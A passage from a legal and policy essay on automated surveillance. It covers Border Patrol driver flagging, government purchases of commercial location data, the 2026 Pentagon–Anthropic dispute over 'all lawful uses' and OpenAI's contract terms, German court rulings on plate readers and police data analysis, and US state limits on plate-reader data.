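Border Patrol can say that this arithmetic misses the point, because a flag is not itself a stop. It prompts an agent to take a look, and officers have never needed reasonable suspicion for that. Doctors likewise order a second test after a positive screening result, knowing that most of these patients are healthy. On this view, a list on which one driver in 112 is a smuggler is still useful, since picking drivers at random would find one in 10,000.

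This is a good reply if the second look brings in new information. Suppose agents correctly dismiss 95 percent of the innocent drivers on the list and keep 90 percent of the smugglers. They would pass 81 smugglers and about 500 innocent drivers on to police. That is a large improvement, but police would still stop about six innocent people for each smuggler.

The second look also takes time. One agent would need 210 eight-hour shifts to review 10,089 flags at ten minutes each, or 21 shifts at one minute each. An agency under pressure to clear the list has a reason to allow only one minute per flag, which gives an agent time to do little more than look again at the trips that caused the flag.

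Careful human review can also fail, as it did in Schott's case. The people who examined his trip knew about the hotel, the colleague and the meeting, and they still asked for the stop. After Schott explained where he had been, the deputy at the roadside treated the tip as a reason to keep looking.

The reply also assumes that the Constitution does not limit looking through the records. If *Kyle* is right that an officer needs a warrant to retrieve a month of one car's sightings, it is hard to see why software may go through everyone's without one. Border Patrol could not get a warrant for that, because it has no suspect when it starts. It could argue that no person reads the records of drivers the software does not flag, much as Norfolk argued that pictures nobody looks at do not track anyone. To test that argument, a driver would first have to prove that the software had examined her trips.

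## The Pentagon, Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

Border Patrol will not say how it obtains the financial data it analyzes. Without a warrant, agencies can buy many kinds of records about Americans from companies, and AI can combine those records into a profile of almost anyone. In early 2026 this practice became part of a public dispute between the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which raise separate issues. On surveillance, the two sides disagreed about whether a promise to obey the law is enough of a limit.

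### How agencies buy data

Commercially available information is data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy from companies. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, described how companies collect and sell it in a brief supporting Anthropic, *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). Apps and websites record where people go and what they read. Data brokers gather these records, combine them with others such as credit files and public records, and sell them.

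A broker called X-Mode, for example, paid app developers to include its code, which sent users' locations to X-Mode. Its sources included a weather app and Muslim prayer and dating apps, and it sold the data to US military customers. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets an analyst draw a shape on a map, see which phones were inside it, and see where else any of them went. The police in *Chatrie* got much the same information from Google, but they first had to ask a magistrate for a warrant.

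The department's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) acknowledged in a 2021 memo that it had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years. It kept the data in a separate database, which staff could query with only internal approval. The agency said it had given that approval five times. Other parts of the department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), bought internet traffic records that can show which websites a person visited.

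Few rules restrict these purchases. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, under which prosecutors got Timothy Carpenter's phone records, limits what phone and internet companies may give the government but does not cover data brokers. The department maintains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main law on spying inside the United States, does not cover the purchases either. The department's 2016 manual lets intelligence staff deliberately gather "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a department function requires it, and the manual counts anything the public can buy as publicly available. A 2024 policy tells all the intelligence agencies to limit their collection of sensitive data as far as is feasible and consistent with their mission.

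That leaves the Fourth Amendment. DIA has called *Carpenter* a narrow decision that does not address purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, has suggested that intelligence work may be exempt, or that the seller can consent to the sale on its own. The consent argument is weak for location data. In 1964 the Supreme Court ruled that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room, and in *Chatrie* it held that people keep a privacy interest in phone location data that a company stores for them.

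The government has a more convincing argument that nobody can reasonably expect to hide from officials what any advertiser may buy, though this depends on how open the market is. The police in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* demanded records from companies, while brokers sell them willingly. No independent court had ruled on the purchases by March 2026, according to Laperruque (2026) in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*. Laperruque works at CDT and helped write its brief.

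Anthropic's chief executive described this gap when he explained the company's refusal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". This is the mosaic theory's argument applied to purchased records. Amodei used it to justify a company's refusal, whereas the judges in *Maynard* had used it to interpret the Constitution.

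### What officials mean by "collect" and "surveillance"

In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and added that it did not do so wittingly. Three months later the public learned that the NSA had been obtaining records of nearly all domestic phone calls. Clapper said in an interview that he thought of the records as books in a library, and that "collecting" one meant taking it off the shelf and opening it. He later called his answer to Wyden "clearly erroneous".

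*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten by non-lawyers who consulted a lawyer, cites this answer as an example of how officials use ordinary words in narrow senses. The department's 2016 manual has since brought "collected" closer to its ordinary meaning by treating information as collected once an intelligence unit receives it, but the official and ordinary meanings of other words still differ.

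One is "surveillance". According to Laperruque, the government has long held that the word covers acquiring data but not what officials do with it afterwards. Under FISA, for example, the NSA may gather the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including those to and from Americans. If an FBI agent then searches the stored messages for a particular American, the government doesn't count the search as surveillance of that person.

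Another is "intentional". Many rules restrict the intentional gathering of Americans' information, but an agency that buys a worldwide dataset to look for foreigners can call the Americans in it "incidental". The prayer app that supplied data to X-Mode had 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if just 1 percent of them were American, the military would have bought the locations of nearly a million Americans without intending to watch any of them.

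The two meanings can be combined. Suppose an agency buys the locations of 100 million phones to find foreign suspects, and a million of the phones belong to Americans. It has not intentionally put those Americans under surveillance. A year later it has an AI system sort through the data and write a profile of each American. This isn't surveillance on the narrow meaning either, because the agency already has the data. An ordinary person would say that the agency had watched a million Americans, but the agency could deny it at both steps, because the definitions, like the sequential approach, consider each step separately.

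The example assumes the most permissive reading of every rule. Astral Codex Ten's guest authors note that officials may generally search incidentally obtained communications only for particular targets. They think agencies have much more freedom with data they have bought, apart from some phone location data. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon planned anything like this, but officials have secretly adopted such readings before, as in the phone records program. The law let the government demand records "relevant" to an investigation, and the government secretly interpreted this to cover records of essentially every domestic call.

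### The demand and the refusal

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

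In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the phrase "any lawful use". He met Amodei on February 24, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of defense contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

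Amodei refused publicly on February 26 and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which the government had never before applied to an American company. He also told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

### The government's case

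Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The principle behind this is serious. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can limit what the military does, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier added its own conditions, officers would have to follow the policies of many private companies as well as the law. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the talks, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's executives told the department it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That would be hard to accept during a military operation.

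The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because military policy and legislation already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, DW reported. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said such use "seems unlikely" given US law, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026).

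If the law already forbids mass surveillance, the Pentagon's best reason for refusing to promise not to do it is that the promise would give Anthropic a say in what the term means. Suppose an analyst uses Claude to sort a purchased dataset that includes information about some Americans. Government lawyers may conclude that this is lawful, while Anthropic calls it mass surveillance and threatens to end the contract. The department would have a dispute with a supplier over an undefined term, possibly in the middle of an operation. But this is a reason to define the term or find another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with a switch.

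### The case for a contractual limit

Anthropic argued that AI has changed what officials can do under laws written without it in mind. Before, officials could buy data on the movements of a million phones but had too few analysts to study it all. Surden made the same point about paper court files. Anthropic also made a technical argument, telling the department that it did not think Claude was safe for this use and that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

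The government would concede less by accepting the second argument, because a manufacturer often knows better than its customers what its product can't do. But that argument would weaken as Claude became more reliable, while the first would grow stronger, since a more capable model could assemble better profiles.

Neither argument makes a contract a strong protection for the public. Anthropic could not see violations of its terms. Its refusal did not stop the department from buying data or from using another company's model to analyze it. The company also seems to have been willing to permit more than many privacy advocates would. The ACLU and CDT cite a New York Times report that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its tools on information gathered under FISA.

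According to the summary of his column at Justia Verdict, the law professor Michael Dorf argued that mass surveillance of this kind may already violate the Fourth Amendment. If so, "all lawful uses" would exclude it. Dorf still thought Anthropic was right to ask for an explicit exception. He found the Pentagon's refusal alarming because it suggested that the administration intended to do what the exception would have forbidden. That inference is too strong, because the Pentagon might have refused in order to keep suppliers from setting terms at all, as Hegseth said.

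*Chatrie*, decided four months after the dispute began, makes Dorf's view of the law more plausible for location data. It gives that view less support for web browsing or shopping records, which the majority did not address. Even where Dorf is right, the word "lawful" would protect people only if a court agreed. Until then, the department's own lawyers decide what counts as lawful, and people rarely learn that they are in a purchased dataset.

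### What "mass surveillance" would cover

Benjamin Wittes, the editor of Lawfare, a website about national security law, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but criticized its terms. Wittes (2026) writes in *The Situation* that "mass surveillance" is not a category in American law. The term covers both cameras outside the Pentagon that match every visitor's face against pictures of known terrorists, which are perfectly legal, and bulk interception of Americans' communications without warrants, which is "wildly illegal". A ban on analyzing any large dataset about Americans could also block studies of disease, or a map of where people live that would help the military avoid hitting them.

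Wittes suggested that Anthropic define surveillance as secretly acquiring bulk data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process, whether or not doing so is legal. His definition would cover things like satellite images as well as communications. But he would let Claude analyze data the government already had, because he thought the company's aim should be to keep Claude from spying on Americans, not to regulate how the government handles lawfully acquired information.

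His criticism of the wording is fair, and it applies to much of the debate. An officer can't follow a limit that nobody has defined, which is also Kerr's complaint about the mosaic theory. But Wittes's definition would leave out most of what worried Amodei, because it covers buying data and not analyzing it. An agency can buy a file of phone locations without Claude, but it needs Claude, or something like it, to make sense of the file.

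A narrower definition could cover analysis without blocking epidemiology. It might bar using Claude to build profiles of identifiable Americans from bulk data for intelligence, policing or defense, unless officials had a warrant or a specific reason to suspect each person. It would allow disease studies and population maps, because neither requires a profile of anyone. Hard cases would remain, such as looking for one unknown spy among thousands of employees with security clearances.

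### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, reached an agreement with the department on February 27, the day Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance among the uses it would not allow, yet the contract permitted "all lawful purposes". After criticism, the company added language on March 2. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

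| Terms | Wording on surveillance | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's demand | "All lawful uses" | Anything that government lawyers consider lawful |
| Anthropic's policy | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | What counts as "mass" and as "surveillance" |
| OpenAI, February 28 | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information" | Monitoring with some constraints, and whether purchased data is "private" |
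| OpenAI, March 2 | No intentional domestic surveillance, including by "procurement or use" of purchased personal data | Americans whose data an agency obtains incidentally |

The February wording did little to restrict the use of purchased data. The department's manual classes anything for sale as publicly available, so department lawyers could argue that the data isn't "private information". A guest post on Astral Codex Ten, written before the March additions, concluded that the published terms did not stop the department from analyzing purchased data about Americans in bulk.

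The March wording is much better. It names purchased data and covers "use" as well as "procurement", so it is more specific on this point than Anthropic's short phrase, and it does not depend on the word "mass". A lawyer for a person in the data could argue that building profiles from it is plainly a deliberate use of purchased data to monitor Americans.

Laperruque pointed to remaining uncertainties. The ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, the same words officials use to exclude incidental data. It also forbids the "use" of purchased data only as a way of tracking, surveilling or monitoring people. If sorting data the government already holds is none of these, the ban would not apply. The contract excerpts OpenAI published do not define tracking, surveillance or monitoring.

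OpenAI also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. This excludes some of the biggest buyers of data. But Laperruque asked whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the department run a task for it, and whether OpenAI would keep the exclusion in later contracts.

OpenAI responded to doubts about the wording by saying it did not rely on wording alone. The department can use the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety systems, including automated classifiers. OpenAI also said engineers with security clearances would work with the department. These measures would let OpenAI notice a violation, which Anthropic could not do. Their effectiveness depends on whether OpenAI may block a use that the department calls lawful, which is unclear from the published excerpts.

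It is also unclear why the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI so close to those it had rejected from Anthropic. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI tied its ban to existing law with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", and so did not claim to forbid anything lawful. If so, the ban adds little to "all lawful purposes". If the ban goes further, the Pentagon agreed to the kind of limit that Hegseth had said no supplier could impose. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael was still exchanging draft terms with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

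### The rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two procurement laws against it. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27, 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that the designation did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Lin noted that the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

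The D.C. Circuit, where Antoine Jones had won his GPS case, reviewed the exclusion under the other law, a 2018 act on federal purchasing security. On September 25 it ruled against Anthropic, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

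On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

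The judges in both cases had to decide how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. They could do that without knowing what the department would have done with Claude, and neither court decided whether the government may use AI to analyze purchased data about Americans. The people whose location data is for sale were not parties to either case.

### Bills on purchased data

Several people on different sides of the dispute thought neither the Pentagon nor a company should be writing these rules. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said so in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* and called for updated rules. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security defended the Pentagon for wanting full control of its tools within the law, but blamed the lack of clear rules for some of the distrust. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official,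 however, thought the department's policies were sufficient and the dispute was mostly about "personalities and politics".

However, the department writes its own policies, and those are easier to change than laws. The strongest argument for Congress to act is that a statute would bind every agency, whichever company's model it used, including others that buy from data brokers, such as the FBI and immigration authorities.

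In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199, with support and opposition in both parties, but it did not become law. The bill would have barred police and intelligence agencies from buying certain customer records, including location data, that they would need a court order to demand from a phone or internet company. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that American agencies would lose access to data that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. Also in April 2024, Congress restricted brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and other adversaries, which partly answered the objection.

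The Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. When the Pentagon dispute broke out a year later, federal law still did not require a warrant for these purchases. Samir Jain of CDT told Fortune (2026) in March that an agency could buy massive amounts of data, have AI analyze it, and in effect carry out mass surveillance without breaking any law.

A warrant requirement for purchases would have filled much of the gap that Amodei described, but not all of it. If Congress required a warrant only for data that agencies could not demand without one, agencies could still buy many financial records, which the third-party doctrine leaves unprotected. The 2024 bill also regulated how agencies get data but not what they do with data they already have, so an agency could still have run an AI system over everything it had bought before the law took effect.

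## Laws written for automated checks: Germany and the US states

German law regulates what police do with data they already hold. It rests on a right to informational self-determination, which the Federal Constitutional Court derived from the constitution in 1983. In principle, this right lets people decide how others use their personal data. German lawyers call a government act that affects the right an interference. An interference is allowed if a statute authorizes it for a legitimate purpose and the reasons for it outweigh the intrusion.

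American judges usually have to choose between requiring a warrant and requiring nothing, while German judges can find a small interference with a right and require a modest justification for it. German judges therefore have less reason to avoid finding an interference.

### Reading a plate and forgetting it

Several car owners challenged laws in the states of Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein that let police scan license plates and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008) summarizes the judgment. The judges reasoned that a plate keeps its protection even though everyone can see it, because people in public still have an interest in not having automatic systems record information about them and keep it for later use. This is nearly the opposite of *Katz*,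 in which whatever a person knowingly exposes to the public gets no protection.

However, the judges held that there was no interference if the computer compared the plate promptly, found no match and deleted it at once without a trace. Interference began only when the system kept a plate. Some American lawyers draw a similar line, arguing that there may be no search if police delete the data or hold it only briefly.

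The car owners still won, because neither law specified what police could look for. The lists could change at any time and might include people under observation, so police could easily have mapped someone's travel. The judges considered looking for stolen cars a mild intrusion but collecting travel patterns a severe one.

### Eight million scans a month

Bavaria's police began using plate readers in 2006. *Automatisierte Kennzeichenerfassung* (2014), a judgment of Germany's Federal Administrative Court, describes how they worked. Cameras photographed each car from behind with an invisible infrared flash. A computer in a locked roadside box read the plate and compared it with lists of wanted vehicles. If the plate didn't match, the computer overwrote the picture with gray and deleted the plate from its working memory, but kept a scrambled code in a log. If it did match, an officer looked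 at the picture and either confirmed the match or clicked "remove".

Bavaria first gathered detailed figures for June to September 2011:

| Each month | Number | Share of all scans |
|---|---|---|
| Plates scanned | About 8 million | All |
| Matches reported by the computer | 40,000 to 50,000 | One in 160 to 200 |
| Matches that were correct | 500 to 600 | One in 13,000 to 16,000 |

Only 1 to 1.5 percent of the reported matches were correct because wanted cars, like the hypothetical smugglers on American highways, were so rare. But officers could easily catch a false match by comparing two plate numbers. At ten seconds each, 45,000 checks a month would take about 125 hours. Border Patrol agents have no such quick way to tell whether an unusual trip is innocent.

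The ratio was still poor years later. Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group that supported drivers' complaints against such laws, put the share of false matches at 98 percent. Bavaria's state government defended the readers by citing arrests, including one of a driver wanted by Belgium over terrorism-related activity. It reported that about 8.5 million vehicles a month passed its 15 fixed sites. Norfolk's cameras, in a single city, recorded cars about five times as often as Bavaria's readers and kept the sightings.

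### Why a scan without a match became an interference

A driver with homes in Bavaria and Austria, who drove about 25,000 kilometers a year, sued in 2008 to stop the Bavarian police from scanning his license plates. A Bavarian appeals court held that a false match would interfere with his rights, because the system would store his plate and police could act on it, but that the state's law justified the interference. The Federal Administrative Court found no interference even from a false match, because an officer would look at the plate only to correct the machine and then delete it.

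In December 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court voted five to two to overrule the lower courts and abandon its own 2008 position. *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) holds that a scan interferes with the rights of every driver it covers, even if the computer finds no match and deletes the plate immediately.

The judges reasoned that a plate reader can find a wanted car only by checking all the others, so the police deliberately include every driver. Each may drive on undisturbed only because the car is not on a police list. The judges contrasted this with cases where computers pick up a stranger's data by accident and discard it, which they did not count as an interference. They thought people should be able to move around "without the feeling of constantly being under surveillance". They also distinguished speed cameras, which record who is driving only after someone has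 broken the limit.

The German judges held that being checked itself impairs a driver's freedom, whatever the result, even if the machine deletes the plate number at once, no officer learns anything and the driver doesn't notice. That is a persuasive description of what the police are doing, but it doesn't show that a momentary check does much harm. This is less of a problem for German judges, because they count the lack of consequences when they weigh the interference. An American judge who called every scan a search would have to explain how police could get a warrant for eight million cars a month.

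The judges considered the interference to be of considerable weight. Instant deletion and the visibility of plates made it lighter. Secrecy made it heavier, as did the scanning of so many people who had given police no reason to check them. They concluded that legislatures must limit several things:

- **Grounds.** Police need a specific reason for scanning at a given time and place. A general wish to find wanted people is not enough.
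- **Purpose.** The scan must protect something of at least considerable weight, such as people's lives or valuable property. The computer may use only lists relevant to that purpose.
- **Place.** Police may not scan everywhere. Checks near a border can be justified as compensation for the open borders within the European Union, but not checks on transit routes across the whole state.
- **Records.** Police must document why they decided to scan, because the drivers will never be told and can't object.

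Police may scan without specific grounds to control risks that drivers themselves create, for example to find uninsured cars.

Bavaria's law failed on some of these points. It allowed scans to prevent any danger, however small, and did not require documentation. The judges left most of the law in place but gave the state until the end of 2019 to fix these faults. Humanistische Union celebrated the ruling as a great victory for civil rights, but it was a victory more in principle than in practice, because Bavaria could keep its cameras if it justified where it put them.

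### When police search their own files

Police also hold reports, witness statements and phone records that they collected lawfully for different cases. In Hesse, officers search across such files with hessenDATA, a platform that uses software from the American company Palantir. They did so thousands of times a year, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organization, challenged the Hesse law that permitted this. Hamburg had passed a similar law but never used it.

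German law already limited how police could reuse data. Under a principle called purpose limitation, they could generally reuse information for the same kind of task that had justified collecting it. To use it for a new purpose, they needed a reason serious enough that the constitution would have let them collect it again by similar means.

On February 16, 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court (2023) ruled that this was no longer always sufficient. When judges developed the principle, people did most of the reviewing and linking, so there were "practical limits on the amount of work that could be done". The software was meant to remove those limits. Surden had described the same loss of protection in paper court files, but the German court held that the constitution required legislatures to respond.

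The judges accepted that detectives have always combined information from different sources. But software can find connections that no detective would have noticed and produce something close to a full profile of a person, so the judges treated the analysis as an interference separate from the original collection. How serious that interference is depends on two things that lawmakers control.

One factor is the data used. An analysis is more intrusive if it draws on more files, or on files about victims and witnesses as well as suspects. A legislature can make it less intrusive by excluding biometric data, setting deletion dates, or requiring officers to add each file by hand.

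The seriousness of the intrusion also depends on the method. Looking up a name is a mild intrusion. The intrusion is more serious if the software searches for statistical oddities without a suspect or a search term, and particularly serious if it rates how dangerous a person is. Self-learning systems raise a further problem because officials may be unable to check how the systems reached a result.

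The more intrusive the software may be, the stricter the conditions for using it:

| What the law allows the software to do | What must justify its use |
|---|---|
| Build detailed profiles, or search very broad data by any method | An identifiable danger to something particularly important, such as life or liberty |
| Carry out a less serious interference, with limited data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable weight, or a lower level of danger to something particularly important |
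| Reveal no more than police could realistically find by hand, or only identify dangerous places | Purpose limitation may be enough, but police still need a reason |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts, not general experience about criminals. Police must be able to say what kind of incident is likely, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is probably involved.

Under the unusual test in the last row, police can use the software with few extra conditions if they could have obtained the same insights "more slowly and laboriously" without automation. If a detective asks for every report that mentions one phone number, the software only saves time, because a human assistant could find those reports by reading files for a week. But if the detective asks for everyone whose contacts resemble those of a burglary gang, the search would not meet the test, because no realistic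 number of assistants could do it.

The word "realistically" separates this test from Rehnquist's in *Knotts*, under which it mattered only whether a police car could have followed the drum of chloroform. But the benchmark measures how much police learn about each person, not how many people they look up, so ten thousand simple lookups could each meet it. The requirement of a reason for each analysis limits the number of lookups only to the extent that someone checks the reasons.

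Hesse's lawyers argued that police were overwhelmed by growing amounts of data and needed the software to prevent terrorism and organized crime. The judges agreed that the aim was legitimate and that automated analysis can be constitutional. They struck down the provisions for putting almost no limits on data or methods while allowing analysis well before any identifiable danger. The most powerful tools were not yet available, but the judges assessed what the law allowed rather than what the software could currently do. In Norfolk, by contrast, Judge Davis refused to rule on cameras that did not exist yet.

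Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse could keep using its provision until September 30, 2023, under temporary conditions. Officers had to suspect that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, expect similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state, and explain in writing why the data was suitable. They could not use information from wiretaps, undercover agents or other intrusive methods.

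### What German lawmakers have done since

Hesse passed a new version of its law before the deadline. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for the state's own analysis system, VeRA, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Bavaria amended its police law in 2024. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, reports that police in several states were using automated analysis by August 2026, and that draft laws would extend it to the federal criminal police and the Federal Police, which guards borders and railways. Rohrbach argues that the drafts do not prevent officers from searching the whole haystack to find one needle.

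Germany's federal government also wants to add two sections on biometric searches and automated analysis to the code of criminal procedure. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) criticizes them for setting low thresholds and not requiring a judge's approval. The powers for automated analysis were still at the planning stage on October 20, 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026).

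Parliament had moved faster on a separate law for the Federal Police. Both chambers approved it on September 25, after a mishap in a July vote, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reported. The plans included real-time biometric matching and the use of AI when the Bundestag first voted, according to taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026).

Legal scholars disagree more about whether lawmakers have followed the 2023 ruling than about the ruling itself. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) write that the judges explained in detail how to make analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which data to include, but that legislatures have made little use of this advice. Botta (2026) goes further in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*. Police merge data about suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before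 anyone runs an analysis. Botta considers this a serious interference in itself, and the laws unconstitutional because they set no deletion dates for the pool. Botta's argument resembles the Norfolk drivers' objection to a stored record that nobody has searched, but German judges have already accepted that merely checking someone is an interference.

Much of the political debate is about the supplier. Joswig (2026) reported in *Dobrindt hält Thiel die Tür auf* that federal interior minister Alexander Dobrindt kept Palantir as an option although security experts advised against it. Hesse's license runs out in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). Rath (2026) wrote in *Der „Einstieg in den Ausstieg“ von Palantir* that the state's interior minister is willing to switch once a competing program has improved. A European supplier could reduce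 the risk, also mentioned by the judges, that a foreign company or government gains access to the data, but it would not change how much police can learn about people from their files.

Pfeffer (2026) notes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that these tools usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

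### What American states limit

The US Constitution does not require state legislatures to write such rules, but some have done so. They have chosen to limit different things.

| State | What is limited | Rule | What police can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Retention | Delete a sighting within three minutes, with narrow exceptions | Receive hotlist alerts |
| Virginia | Retention, purpose and sharing | Delete after 21 days, query only for listed purposes, share only within the state | Receive alerts and search three weeks of sightings |
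| Florida | Place | Remove readers from state roads, under an order of August 2026 | Use cameras elsewhere |

New Hampshire's rule is closest to the system in Bavaria. Police may keep a sighting if, for example, it leads to an arrest or a citation, but otherwise they have no travel history to search. If Norfolk followed this rule, its cameras would hold about 2,900 sightings at any moment, compared with roughly 29 million under Virginia's 21-day limit.

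Virginia lets police use license plate readers only to investigate a crime they reasonably suspect has taken place, to search for missing people, and for a few similar tasks. Alaniz's lookup in Tulsa would probably have broken this rule, since a missed turn signal is not a crime. But police don't have to suspect the driver, so a detective investigating a burglary may look up cars whose owners are not suspects. The limit on sharing data matters most to people like Arrington, whose car passes cameras in several cities, but it protects her little within Virginia because police there can still pool their data.

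Florida's order limits where cameras can be, which the other two states leave open. Such a rule is easy to enforce, since anyone can see whether a camera is still on its pole. It is also blunt, because removing a camera ends alerts for stolen cars along with the stored travel history. A driver can also still pass many cameras on other roads.

Germany's 2018 ruling combines limits on place and purpose with near-instant deletion. None of the American rules in the table combines all three, and none caps the number of queries. The lack of a cap matters more once AI agents can run the queries.

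### Whether anyone checks

A deletion rule can run automatically, but enforcing a rule about the purpose of a search depends on the reasons officers type in. Officers in Norfolk ran more than 230,000 searches before anyone checked them.

Similar problems have arisen outside Norfolk. California's state auditor examined four police agencies in 2020 and found that they had done little or none of the auditing of officers' searches that state law called for. In Los Angeles, 99.9 percent of the 320 million stored images showed vehicles that were not on a hotlist when the camera recorded them. Illinois restricts the use of its plate data for immigration enforcement, but in 2025 its secretary of state announced that an audit had found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to the data.

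These findings are clearer evidence of weak supervision than of misuse, because an agency that never checks for misuse will have few cases of it to report. They also suggest that a required reason is of little use unless someone compares it with a real case.

Norfolk's representative called that comparison too time-consuming, which is true of 230,000 searches but not of a sample. If 1 percent of searches are improper, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. An auditor who spent five minutes on each search could check the sample in 25 hours. The German judges suggested random checks for the same reason in 2023. The auditor would catch an officer who typed "la la la la", but not one who copied the number of a real case to look up a former partner. To catch the second officer, the auditor would also have to ask what the lookup had to do with the case.

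### The cost of deleting early

Deleting records quickly can destroy useful evidence. Suppose a witness reports a hit-and-run ten minutes later and remembers only a blue pickup with a roof rack. New Hampshire police would already have deleted the record of the truck, while an officer in Virginia could search for every blue pickup that passed nearby. Virginia's three-week limit would also preserve records of a burglary that a family discovers after a two-week vacation, but not of a murder that police learn of a month later.

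Early deletion especially hurts investigations of repeated crimes. The robberies in Carpenter's case took place over four months. If police had relied on plate readers with a 21-day limit, they would have had to search within 21 days of each robbery and save the results to notice that one car kept appearing. They could have done this, and each search would have started from a known crime, but detectives don't always recognize a series until several crimes have happened.

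Nobody can say how many cases each extra day of storage would solve without data on how old the sightings were when police used them. Cities and vendors could publish this data, since the software records when each sighting and each search took place. If most useful sightings were less than three days old, Virginia's legislature could cut the state's limit to three days with little harm to investigations.

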